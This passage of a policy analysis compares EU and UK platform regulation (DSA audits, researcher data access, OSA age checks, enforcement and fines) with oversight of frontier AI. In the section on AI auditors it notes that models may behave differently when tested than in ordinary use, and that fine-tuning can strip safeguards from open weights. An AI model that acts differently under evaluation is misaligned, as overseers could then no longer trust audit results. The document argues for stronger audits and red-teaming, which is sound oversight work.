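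The bigger difficulty may be that companies have few auditors to choose from. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Conflict-of-interest rules exclude some firms, and others lack the necessary expertise in both law and algorithms. Solarova and colleagues mention publicly funded audit bodies as one alternative. The Commission could also choose the auditor and charge the company for the audit.

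### Why a weak audit may still be worth having

Zornetta regards the first audits as an important step, although they fall well short of thorough verification. Financial auditors developed their standards over decades, while platform auditors had to start with a new law, no case law and companies that had barely documented their systems. Even a cautious audit forces a company to record how it interprets its duties, which outsiders can then challenge. For example, outsiders could dispute Meta's 72 hours only after EY's report disclosed the figure.

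Some evidence suggests that standards can come later. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their own child protection measures with those guidelines, which they had not done a year earlier. Pornhub's auditor, FTI, rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row and rejected its reasons for not checking ages across its site. Pornhub's refusal to change shows that an audit has little effect unless the Commission acts on it.

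Holznagel warns against letting the first audits become the model for later ones. This is a real danger because a firm that has built its procedures around checking documents will be reluctant to start again. Imperfect audits are therefore easiest to justify if the regulator reads the first round quickly, says which methods were inadequate and sets minimum tests for the next. The Commission did part of this for one subject in its guidelines on minors. According to Albert, the Commission had not yet formally addressed whether auditors may withhold opinions during an investigation.

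### Access for outside researchers

Researchers can look for harms that neither the company nor its auditor thought to examine. Article 40 of the DSA gives them two ways to access a platform's data.

The first route gives researchers access to internal data. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the researcher's funding, data security and independence from commercial interests, among other things. The research has to help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge whether a company's measures against them are adequate. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a request for the data. The company can ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

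The second route covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts and view counts. Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations can use this route without a regulator's approval. It lets them collect the data in bulk, as many social scientists did through Twitter's free data service until the company ended it in 2023.

The Commission's detailed rules for the first route took effect only in October 2025, so that route has had little time to produce results. One early user is AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, it is using vetted access to investigate whether people who read Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, stop clicking through to news sites, which could damage media pluralism. Google's data on searches and clicks could help answer this far better than publicly visible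 information. Vermeulen and Lemoine's account, from September 2026, reports no findings yet.

Other studies show that outsiders can find problems without internal data. Solarova and colleagues cite research on the explanations TikTok gives for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos, TikTok's explanation to test accounts was "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never posted a comment. An auditor who relied on the company's explanations would have accepted a false account of how the system worked.

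Delay harms such research because posts disappear. One study that Sekwenz and colleagues cite found that about 2% of collected posts became unavailable each month during the first 18 months. At that rate, a researcher who waits 18 months for access loses roughly 30% of the material, and probably a larger share of the posts that broke the rules.

Audits have done little to help enforce Article 40. KPMG found no negative conclusions on it in the second round of audits, and attributes the limited assurance partly to limited testing and open investigations. An auditor could test compliance by applying for data as an ordinary researcher.

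ChatGPT will come under Article 40 when OpenAI's top-tier duties begin in January 2027. Researchers could then ask for internal data on how it selects and cites news sources. Access to public data will probably be less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private. If ChatGPT follows the timetable of earlier services, its first audit report may not be public until early 2028.

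### Outside evaluators and auditors for frontier AI

The AI Act's code of practice requires outside testing in addition to the developer's own. Independent evaluators must test a model for systemic risks unless it is similar to, or safer than, one whose risks are already acceptable. A developer is also exempt from this requirement if it searches early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds no suitable evaluator. This second exemption could matter a great deal if there are as few qualified evaluators as there are DSA auditors. After release, developers must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible.

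These evaluators test the model, while an auditor in the DSA sense would check whether the developer kept its promises, such as running the tests in its safety framework or restricting who can access the model's weights. A company could pass one check and fail the other, so a regulator needs both.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The companies also agreed to set up internal safety teams, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

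The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards. This short gap may do no harm if the auditors wait. But if the standards turn out to be vague, the companies will probably supply the definitions, as Meta did for EY. The Accord is also voluntary and leaves the hiring to the companies, so a developer that disliked a critical report could look for another auditor, as X did. Requiring companies to publish their reasons for any change of auditor, along with the outgoing auditor's last findings, would make this more embarrassing while adding very little burden.

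AI auditors also need some things that platform auditors don't, most importantly access to a model before release, early enough to delay the launch if the results are bad. A DSA audit covers the previous year, which is too slow for models that companies replace within months.

The auditor also needs access to more than the public version of the model, whose safeguards can hide what it can do. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that "black-box" access, which only lets an auditor enter prompts and read the replies, is insufficient for a rigorous AI audit, and Sekwenz and colleagues repeat the point. Depending on the risk, an auditor may need a version without safeguards, the model's internal activity, details of its training and the company's unpublished test results. Models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

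Random sampling works well for moderation but is a poor way to look for rare but catastrophic behaviour. Suppose a model gives real help with a weapon in one of every 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 385 conversations would include no such case more than 99% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, an auditor would need to check about 300,000 conversations and find no failures, and even that would not show what a determined expert could get out of the model. The auditor has to search for the failure deliberately, using specialists in biology or hacking who try as hard as a real attacker would.

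Such access creates a security risk, because thieves could steal the weights from an evaluator who has a copy. The developer could instead keep the weights on its own computers and let evaluators work there under supervision, as long as it does not choose their tests or know in advance which ones they will run. The AI Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Because there are only a few frontier developers, the AI Office could routinely use this power to evaluate the most dangerous capabilities, and leave company-paid auditors to check records, security and whether the developer followed its own framework.

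## Age checks and other controls on who may use a service

Age checks limit who can use a service, whereas most duties in the platform laws change how it works for everyone. Outsiders can measure the effects of age checks more easily than those of any other part of the OSA. Age checks are also the closest parallel in platform regulation to deciding whom to trust with a dangerous model, which frontier AI developers already have to do.

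### What "highly effective" means

The OSA requires a service that shows pornography to use age assurance that is "highly effective" at establishing whether a user is a child. The duty began in January 2025 for sites that publish their own pornography and in July 2025 for services where users post it. A social network has the same duty only if it allows pornography or material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, although the children's code recommends checks in some other cases.

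Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) repeats the four criteria in the regulator's guidance:

- **Technical accuracy:** the method gives the right answer in tests.
- **Robustness:** it still works in real conditions, such as bad lighting or a user who is trying to fool it.
- **Reliability:** it gives consistent results that rest on trustworthy evidence.
- **Fairness:** it does not work much worse for some groups of people than for others.

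Ofcom has not set a minimum score for any of them. It lists seven methods that are "capable of being" highly effective. A site can match a photo of the user to an identity document, estimate age from a face, or ask a bank to confirm that a customer is an adult. It can check a credit card, ask a mobile network whether the number has an adult-content block, estimate age from where else an email address has been used, or accept proof from a digital identity service. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" does not count.

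The words "capable of being" matter, because a service can choose a listed method and still set it up badly. Ofcom expects face and document checks to include liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. It also expects services that estimate age to use a "challenge age" above 18, as shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification.

### How a buffer above 18 works

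As an invented example, suppose that software estimates ages with errors that follow a normal distribution around the true age, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years and so an average error of about two years. If a site sets its threshold at T, a person of age *a* passes with probability 1 − Φ((T − *a*)/2.5), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Anyone whose estimated age is below T has to prove their age in another way.

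| True age | Outcome | Threshold 18 | Threshold 21 | Threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Let through | 11.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 17 | Let through | 34.5% | 5.5% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | Challenged | 21.2% | 65.5% | 97.7% |
| 25 | Challenged | 0.3% | 5.5% | 50.0% |
| 30 | Challenged | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2.3% |

Suppose a service has 10,000 visitors: 500 aged 17, 1,500 aged 20, 3,000 aged 25 and 5,000 aged 30. With a threshold of 18, the software lets through about 172 of the 17-year-olds and challenges 326 adults. At 21, it lets through 27 and challenges about 1,150 adults. At 25, it lets through almost none and challenges about 3,080. Raising the threshold from 18 to 21 therefore means challenging about six more adults for each extra child stopped, while raising it from 21 to 25 means challenging about 70 more.

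The buffer's effectiveness depends on the second check, because a challenged child may pass that one too. Accuracy can also differ between groups. If the standard deviation were 4 years for people with a certain skin tone, a threshold of 21 would let through 15.9% of their 17-year-olds and challenge 15.9% of their 25-year-olds, nearly three times the rates in the table. Fairness therefore has to be a separate criterion, because average accuracy can be good even when both error rates are high for one group.

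Almost all the pornography services Ofcom examined that used face estimation had a challenge age, but four of the five social media services that put specific content behind an age check did not.

### What changed after July 2025

Ofcom used its legal powers to demand data from 32 services. Those services completed over 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The sample is not representative, and the number of checks does not measure how accurate they were.

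Age checks appear to be more common on popular pornography sites than on less popular ones. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular sites in the UK had age checks, including all of the top ten, up from 41 the previous August. Ten more blocked UK users. But the top 100 receive only a little over a fifth of UK visitors to adult sites, according to estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb used by Ofcom. Among 226 sites, about 90% of those with high traffic had checks, compared with 25% or fewer of those with low traffic. The number of top-100 sites with checks has also fallen steadily since January 2026, because sites without them have become more popular.

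Similarweb's estimates for about 21,000 adult services show daily visitors falling by roughly a third after the checks began. The figure is rough because it includes some businesses that are not pornography sites and misses people who were using a VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be in another country. In a smaller group of 58 pornography sites, traffic fell sharply at those that introduced checks in July 2025 and stayed broadly stable at those that never did. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000.

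This gives sites a reason not to comply. The median cost of a check was about 6p among the companies that supplied usable figures. Losing visitors to a rival that ignores the law costs far more, especially for a free site funded by advertising.

Evidence about children comes from several studies, and they do not all point the same way:

| What Ofcom measured | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to pornography sites | Tracking software on the devices of children aged 8 to 14, October 2025 to March 2026 | 8% visited one in a month; half of them visited only sites with checks |
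| Harmful content of all kinds | Survey of what children aged 11 to 17 recalled from the past four weeks | 70% before the duties, 73% after |
| Use of dating apps | Panel of internet users aged 15 to 17 | 12% in May 2025, 12% in December 2025 |
| VPN use to get round age limits | Survey of children aged 11 to 17, March 2026 | 5% in the past six months |

The tracking study is the most informative because it does not depend on what children admit. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests many children met a check and left. But almost half of the 257 sites they visited had no check. Ofcom could follow only five children who visited pornography sites both before and after the change. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, while four of the five visited more sites. Five children are far too few for a general conclusion, though the pattern fits the traffic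 data.

Search engines help children find the unprotected sites. When Ofcom searched Google for general pornographic terms in May 2026, a third of first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked UK users. Google and Microsoft's Bing have agreed to work on the problem.

The figures for dating apps are imprecise because the December sample included only 118 teenagers, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The apps have since begun adding challenge ages and liveness checks.

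Few children seem to bypass age checks, but the number is hard to measure. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reports that 5% of children said they had bypassed an age check and 16% thought they could. A quarter of those aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN for any purpose in the previous six months. Ofcom acknowledges that children may under-report things they are not supposed to do. For pornography, sites without age checks probably matter more than VPNs, since children can use those sites without bypassing anything.

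Age checks are weakest on social media. Four services in Ofcom's sample relied first on age inference, which guesses a user's age from their behaviour and account. The number of users that some of these services treated as children was consistently lower than Ofcom's own estimate of how many children use them. Part of the gap may come from people who use a service without logging in, but Ofcom thinks some services may have missed a significant proportion of their child users. When Ofcom announced the findings in July, it noted that TikTok was already under investigation.

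### Enforcing the checks

Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on 16 January 2025 and began by writing to hundreds of providers responsible for thousands of sites (Ofcom, *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content*, 2025). By July 2026 it had opened 23 investigations covering 88 adult services, 73% of which had introduced age checks or blocked UK users. It had fined seven providers by then, and it fined more in the autumn.

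The case of Xgroovy, a pornography site, shows how slow enforcement can be. Ofcom opened its investigation on 10 September 2025, according to *Investigation into the provider of Xgroovy.com's compliance* (2025). It fined the provider 359 days later, on 4 September 2026, charging £700,000 for having no effective age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. The breach it punished ran only from July to November 2025. By the time of the fine, the site had added age checks and then blocked UK users, and the headline of Ofcom's announcement noted that the site "deploys age checks". The investigation may have caused these changes, but the fine can hardly have done so, since it came after them.

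AVS Group, by contrast, introduced suitable checks on all 18 of its adult sites only after Ofcom issued a decision threatening daily penalties for as long as the breach continued. The company had not paid its main fines as of the last update to Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance*, so a regulator can evidently change a company's behaviour without collecting its fines. According to Digital Policy Alert, the latest fine in the series, £285,000 for the provider of Porntrex, came on 27 November 2026, just over a year after the investigation opened.

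A newer problem arises when a service relies on age checks done by other companies. Pornhub stopped accepting new UK registrations in February 2026. In May it introduced a system for some UK users that relies on signals from other companies, including Apple, that a person has already passed an age check. Ofcom opened an investigation into Pornhub's owner, Aylo, on 23 September. According to InternetUA's *У Британії розпочали розслідування щодо Pornhub через перевірку віку* (2026), Ofcom is concerned that Aylo did not test the system enough before launch. The regulator is not investigating Apple's own check, and says that the provider stays responsible wherever the check takes place.

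That seems the right rule, at least until the law gives device makers duties of their own. A site should be able to rely on someone else's age check, since asking people to prove their age once is less intrusive than asking them on every site. But if the site could also transfer the legal risk, it would have little reason to find out whether the check works. The same rule would suit an AI developer that sells access to its model through a cloud company and relies on that company to vet customers.

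The government is moving towards checks on devices. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy told the Commons on 8 September that the government would bring in a law requiring major technology companies to build protections for children into devices. She said ministers would reconsider if the companies acted first.

### Privacy, free expression and the EU's app

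Age checks can create records that attackers want to steal. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that attackers who broke into a customer-service contractor may have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had used the images to review appeals about age. Appeals are necessary because the software will wrongly reject some adults, but they can create the store of documents that the main check was designed to avoid.

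Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, reply that companies must obey both online safety and data protection law and may not neglect one to satisfy the other. The age-check method must be necessary and proportionate to the risk. Many of the companies Ofcom examined said they kept little data. One pornography service reported that its contractor deleted face images and identity documents within an hour, and two social media services said they processed faces only on the user's own device. These are the companies' own descriptions. Discord's case suggests looking at every contractor that handles the data, including those that don't run the age check.

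The free-expression objection is harder to answer. Pornography is mostly lawful for adults, and some adults will stop watching it rather than show a website their face or passport. Ofcom's survey of people who had used online pornography found that eight in ten were uncomfortable using a credit card to prove their age to view it. In a survey by the charity Lucy Faithfull Foundation, 47% of adults said they watched less pornography after the duties began. Some may be glad of this, but the figure at least shows that the checks affect adults as well as children.

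The regulators' best reply is that a service with mixed content can check only the people who want to see restricted material. Ofcom allows this, and five of the nine social media services in its sample did it. Selective checking works only if the service labels content sensibly. If a forum restricts discussions of sexual assault along with pornography, an adult looking for support has to pass a check to read lawful advice.

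The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines under the DSA are stricter about accuracy. For pornography and gambling, they recommend verifying age through documents or an official identity, and they accept estimation only as a temporary measure. Estimation is meant mainly for lower-risk services. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform protects minors adequately. In the UK, face estimation accounted for 68% of completed checks on the pornography services Ofcom examined, so the most common method on those services is one the Commission wants such sites to replace.

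The Commission has tried to solve the privacy problem with an app. A user proves their age to the app once, for example with an electronic identity card, and the app then tells a website only that the user is over 18, not who they are. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain were the first countries to test it. The app protects privacy better than sending a passport to a pornography site, but people also have to be willing to install it. UK experience is discouraging. Digital identity services handled only 2% of the completed checks in Ofcom's pornography sample, and one provider dropped the option after a week because users abandoned the process.

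### Chatbots and the under-16 rules

Children have taken up AI chatbots faster than adults. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports research released on 24 November. Its headline figure is for children aged 11 to 17, 81% of whom had used a chatbot in the past six months, compared with 64% of adults, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so daily. Homework and hobbies were common reasons, while 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot for company or to have someone to talk to.

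Many chatbots fall outside the OSA, but one that can generate pornographic content is covered, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*. Other companies have introduced controls without a UK duty to do so. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its software uses signals such as how long an account has existed, when the person is active and what age they gave. If it estimates that a user is probably under 18, ChatGPT applies stricter limits. An adult misclassified in this way can have the limits removed by taking a selfie for a face check.

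This is a form of age inference, and Ofcom has doubts about using age inference on social media. A chatbot may have better evidence than a video app, because people write to it at length, but a child still has to use it for a while before their age can be estimated. Even a low error rate can also affect many adults. Suppose a chatbot has 30 million adult and 4 million child users, and its software detects 90% of the children and misclassifies 5% of the adults. It misses 400,000 children and restricts 1.5 million adults, who make up 29% of everyone it restricts. Many of those adults will then have to hand over the data that age prediction was meant to make unnecessary.

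Mistakes in age checks do less harm when the restricted version of a service is still useful. An adult mistaken for a teenager can still get a chatbot's help with a spreadsheet, though a teenager mistaken for an adult loses some protection. A chatbot company can therefore treat users of uncertain age as children without denying them the service, whereas a pornography site would have to turn them away.

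The UK government's plans for under-16s leave less room for that compromise. On 15 June 2026 it announced a ban on certain social media services and on platforms with risky features such as livestreaming and contact with strangers. It expected to lay the regulations, made under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, before Parliament by the end of the year and bring them into force in spring 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* that limits on chatbots were also under discussion.

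Checking for 16 is harder than checking for 18. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026) summarises Ofcom's finding that age inference is unlikely to support a meaningful ban at the point of entry. Credit cards do not help because 16-year-olds cannot have one. In the earlier example, a three-year buffer would put the threshold at 19, and 88% of people who had just turned 16 and 79% of 17-year-olds would need a second check. Many people that age have no driving licence to prove their age. Ofcom promised Parliament a rapid assessment of suitable methods by the end of October.

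### Restricting access to dangerous models

Anthropic restricted access much more tightly in April 2026, when it withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

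Like an age check, the restriction keeps some people from using a product because of the harm they might do or suffer. But a developer cannot establish intent from a document, as it could with age, and a security engineer and a criminal may type the same request. The developer has to rely on substitutes such as an organisation's identity, its reason for wanting access and a record of what its staff do with the model.

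The tolerable error rate is also much lower for access to frontier AI than for age checks. An age check that stops 95% of children prevents most of the harm it targets. But suppose a developer gives 50 organisations access to a model, and each lets 200 employees use it. If each of the 10,000 employees independently has a one in 10,000 chance of misusing the model or leaking access during a year, the chance of at least one incident is about 63%. One incident could cause serious damage, so developers need to supplement vetting with monitoring, limits on what each user can do and a way to cut off access quickly.

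Restricting access too tightly also does harm. A hospital that cannot use the model may leave its systems open to attackers who later obtain a similar one, which is more serious than an adult missing some entertainment by declining an age check. It therefore matters who decides which organisations get access. Anthropic decided this itself, and applicants had no regulator to complain to. The OSA's criteria would help if a regulator adapted them to require developers to publish their conditions for access, test whether their vetting works in practice and offer an appeal.

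Anthropic relaxed the arrangement within about two months. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This approach screens requests instead of people, much as a social network checks age only when someone opens restricted content. Far more people can use the model, but safety then depends on recognising dangerous requests, including those a user has split into harmless-looking parts.

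None of these controls work once a model's weights are openly released. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without approval, and a skilled person can remove its safeguards by training it further. Traffic data from pornography sites show a milder version of this problem, since users went to sites without age checks while sites with them lost visitors. Ofcom can pursue the sites without checks one by one and ask search engines to make them harder to find, but it can't do this with copies of a model on private computers.

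Restricting access to one developer's model still gives defenders time to repair their software if open models take time to catch up. If an equally capable open model appears eight months later, defenders have had those months to make repairs. They need to know roughly how long they have, so a regulator that relies on restricted access would have to track what open models can do. Controls on customer access also don't protect against a thief who takes the weights or an employee who already has them. Those risks call for security duties like the one in Article 55, which may not cover a model that its developer has never placed on the EU market.

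## Investigations, fines and orders

The duties in the platform laws, from risk assessments to age checks, depend on the regulator's ability to act against companies that ignore them. By early October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines under the OSA and collected less than 2% of their total value. The European Commission's first three fines under the DSA were far larger, but each case took more than a year and a half. Both regulators have also got companies to change their services without fining them, sometimes within days.

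### How a UK case proceeds

A case under the OSA often begins with a request for information, which the company must answer accurately, completely and on time. Ofcom can fine a company for ignoring a request as well as for breaching a safety duty. When Xgroovy's provider ignored a request, Ofcom fined it £30,000 and added £200 a day until it answered or until 3 November 2026, whichever came first. Ignoring the request could therefore cost the provider about £42,000 at most, compared with £700,000 for its lack of age checks. A company whose records would prove a serious breach might prefer to be fined for withholding them.

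Large companies have challenged such requests in court. In February 2026 Ofcom asked Meta, TikTok and X how many posts they had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content. The companies argued that the requests were disproportionate, and X said that answering would cost it millions of pounds. The High Court rejected their case on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). The ruling should help Ofcom get a baseline that companies' own risk assessments have lacked. But it came about eight months after the requests, and some AI developers replace their leading model in less time.

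If Ofcom suspects a breach, it can open a formal investigation. It then issues a provisional decision, lets the company respond, and makes a final decision that can combine a fine with an order to take specific steps.

Ofcom can also offer "compliance remediation", in which a provider makes specific improvements to avoid formal action. In September 2026 Ofcom announced that, under this process, one file-sharing service had revised its risk assessment and taken steps to introduce hash matching for images of child abuse.

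### How an EU case proceeds

The Commission's procedure for very large platforms has more stages:

1. **Information request.** A company does not have to answer a "simple" request, but the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading answer. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine the company for not replying.
2. **Formal proceedings.** The Commission announces which duties it thinks the company may have breached and continues to gather evidence.
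3. **Preliminary findings.** The Commission sets out its case, and the company can examine the file and reply.
4. **Decision.** The Commission can find a breach, impose a fine and order the company to comply.
5. **Action plan.** For breaches of the special duties on very large services, the company proposes a remedy. The board of national regulators has one month to give its opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide and set a deadline for carrying out the plan.

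Before the final decision, a company can offer commitments to resolve the Commission's concerns. If the Commission accepts the commitments, they become legally binding, and it can fine the company for breaking them. Peers describes this as effectively a settlement.

The quickest example concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos. In August 2024, 105 days after the Commission opened the case, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. Settlements can take much longer. Meta's commitments on reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation decisions became binding on 30 November 2026, 13 months after preliminary findings, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

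A company can settle part of a case and contest the rest. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* reports that AliExpress, an online marketplace owned by China's Alibaba, settled concerns about matters such as the transparency of its advertising and recommendations. On the same day, the Commission preliminarily found that AliExpress had failed to deal properly with the risk of illegal products, and that part of the case ended in a fine.

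### The first three EU fines

| Company | Proceedings opened | Decision | Time taken | Fine | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | 718 days | €120 million | Changes to the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, followed by an outside audit |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 May 2026 | 574 days | €200 million | A new risk assessment with reliable metrics |
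| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 20 July 2026 | 858 days | €550 million | An action plan, due by 20 October 2026 |

The three cases took an average of 717 days, or almost two years. The Commission reached its preliminary findings against X in July 2024, after about seven months, but needed another 17 months to reach a decision. A company's right to reply is important, but a procedure could probably be faster if most of the time passes after the regulator has set out its case.

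A decision also does not end the breach. X had 60 working days to tell the European Commission how it would stop misleading users with its blue checkmarks, and 90 to submit an action plan on its other two breaches. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will improve the search tools in its advertising archive, process researchers' applications faster, give them public data for free and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect it automatically.

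The board of national regulators considered these changes only partially adequate. In June 2026 it judged the overall plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in X's proposed audit. The Commission accepted the plan a month later after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry it out, so researchers may not get the promised access until January 2027, 37 months after the case began. X must then submit the audit and fully implement any recommendations it contains. This condition could matter because X refused to carry out some of its auditor's recommendations after the first yearly DSA audit.

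In the AliExpress decision, the Commission had to answer a harder question, whether the company's safety measures worked. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) lists the failures the Commission found. AliExpress had not checked whether it employed enough people to review suspicious listings. It judged its moderation by a single measure that overstated the results, although its own tests showed dangerous products staying online for weeks after being flagged. Sellers avoided stricter checks by listing products in the wrong category, and AliExpress did not enforce its penalties against repeat offenders.

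This is encouraging for AI regulation because the Commission used the company's own test results to challenge the measure the company preferred. The AI Office could do the same with a developer that reported only its most favorable safety test result.

The fine was still small for a company of this size. Eunews (2026) puts Alibaba's turnover at €120 billion, which makes the fine about 0.46% of that, against a legal maximum of 6%. The Commission treated the DSA's novelty as a mitigating factor, an argument that will become less convincing with each decision. AliExpress plans to appeal, according to DW.

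### Why most of Ofcom's fines remain unpaid

Ofcom told a House of Lords committee in a letter of 6 October 2026 that it had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000, which is less than 2% of the amount fined. Some of the fines were recent, but excluding the £730,000 that Xgroovy's provider had owed for only a month raises the share to at most about 2.2%.

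The main reason is the kind of company Ofcom has fined. Much of its early enforcement concerned smaller services that pose specific risks, the vast majority of which operate from abroad. If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment for the debt and send bailiffs to seize them. If it has none, Ofcom may need foreign police or private investigators to find out who owns the company and what they own. A foreign court may then refuse to recognise the UK judgment. Some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where company registers reveal very little.

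Ofcom also cannot seek a business disruption measure just because a fine is unpaid. It can ask a court for one only while a service is breaching its duties, so a site that introduces proper age checks or blocks UK users can refuse to pay for its earlier breach without risking such an order.

Ofcom suggested five changes to the law:

- Let it seek an order against a service that has stopped breaking the law but could easily start again, for example by lifting its block on UK users.
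- Let it seek an order for non-payment alone.
- Make interim orders easier to get. Ofcom now has to show that a breach is likely, which takes almost as much evidence as a full order. It would prefer to show grounds for suspicion, urgency and a risk of serious harm.
- Make clear that a court order can extend to new copies of a site without another hearing.
- Consider letting Ofcom itself order temporary action in urgent cases.

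Seeking an order for non-payment would work better against companies that still earn money in the UK. A pornography site that now checks ages, for example, would have a strong reason to pay its fine if it could otherwise lose its UK advertising. A site that has already left the UK would lose much less, perhaps only the chance to return. The change is still worth making, because a provider could no longer keep its UK business while ignoring the fine.

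The low collection rate understates what enforcement achieved. Xgroovy's provider and AVS Group both changed their sites, and children benefit from an age check whether or not the fine is paid. But other companies can see that fines often go unpaid, which should make them less afraid of being fined.

### X's promises on hate and terrorist content

Ofcom has also accepted public commitments from a large company in place of a formal finding. In December 2025 it began examining how the biggest social networks deal with reports of illegal hate and terrorist content. Evidence from several expert organisations suggested that such content persisted on some of them. Ofcom's statement of 15 May 2026 sets out what X then promised:

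- X will review reports made through its dedicated UK tool within 24 hours on average, measured over three months.
- It will review at least 85% of those reports within 48 hours.
- It will withhold UK access to accounts reported for terrorist content if it determines that a banned terrorist organisation runs them.
- It will consult experts on its reporting systems and send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

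These targets are easy to measure, but they allow long delays. Suppose X reviews 85% of reports after 10 hours and the other 15% after 100 hours. The average is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 100 = 23.5 hours, so X meets both targets even though 15% of reports wait over four days. A maximum time for the most serious reports would close this gap.

X also promised to review the content, which is different from removing it. The Good Law Project, a campaign group whose complaint preceded Ofcom's review, describes the targets as removal times, but Ofcom does not describe them that way in its text.

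The difference became important in October, when X submitted its first quarterly report. X had met the targets, but Ofcom questioned how effective X's removal tools were. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* reports that the same illegal content seemed to be reappearing on the site, and that Ofcom had heard mixed accounts of X's work with outside experts. Ofcom planned to check X's figures with its own tests.

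The commitments were a reasonable first step, since a formal investigation could easily have taken longer than the five months between the promises and the first data. But Ofcom accepted targets for speed without a target for the result it wanted, less illegal content on X. A regulator that accepts promises from an AI developer should avoid the same mistake. For example, a promise to review every dangerous capability within a week would mean little without a commitment to fix the problems the review finds.

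### Is enforcement slow, or is it starting to work?

Critics could fairly say that the regulators have been slow and have chosen easy targets. Ofcom gained the power to enforce the illegal content duties in March 2025 but opened its first formal investigation into Meta only in October 2026. The providers it has fined are mostly small. The EU's targets are large companies, but the breaches in its first decision were among the easier ones to prove, because anyone could look at X's checkmarks or try to search its advertising archive.

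Ofcom can easily show that a pornography site has no age check, but collecting a fine from the site's owner can be very hard, so "easy target" is not quite the right description of its cases. Small services can also be dangerous, and Ofcom would have left many children unprotected if it had pursued only famous companies.

There is also evidence that investigations change companies' behaviour before any fine. Ofcom opened a case against X on 12 January 2026, after reports that people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. According to Ofcom (2026), X said by 15 January that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom then planned to test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled.

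During the investigation, Ofcom found that some users could reach pornography on X without proving their age. X changed its systems, and Ofcom dropped that issue from the investigation to concentrate on illegal content and complaints. X has also blocked pornography in the Grok app for people with UK internet addresses, although users can get round the block with a VPN.

The quick change to Grok may owe as much to public anger as to Ofcom, and it was incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, describes findings that Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said the people in them had not consented. X announced a fix in three days, but finding out whether the fix worked and whether X had broken the law took much longer. Ofcom's investigation entered its decision stage only in October, nine months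 after it began.

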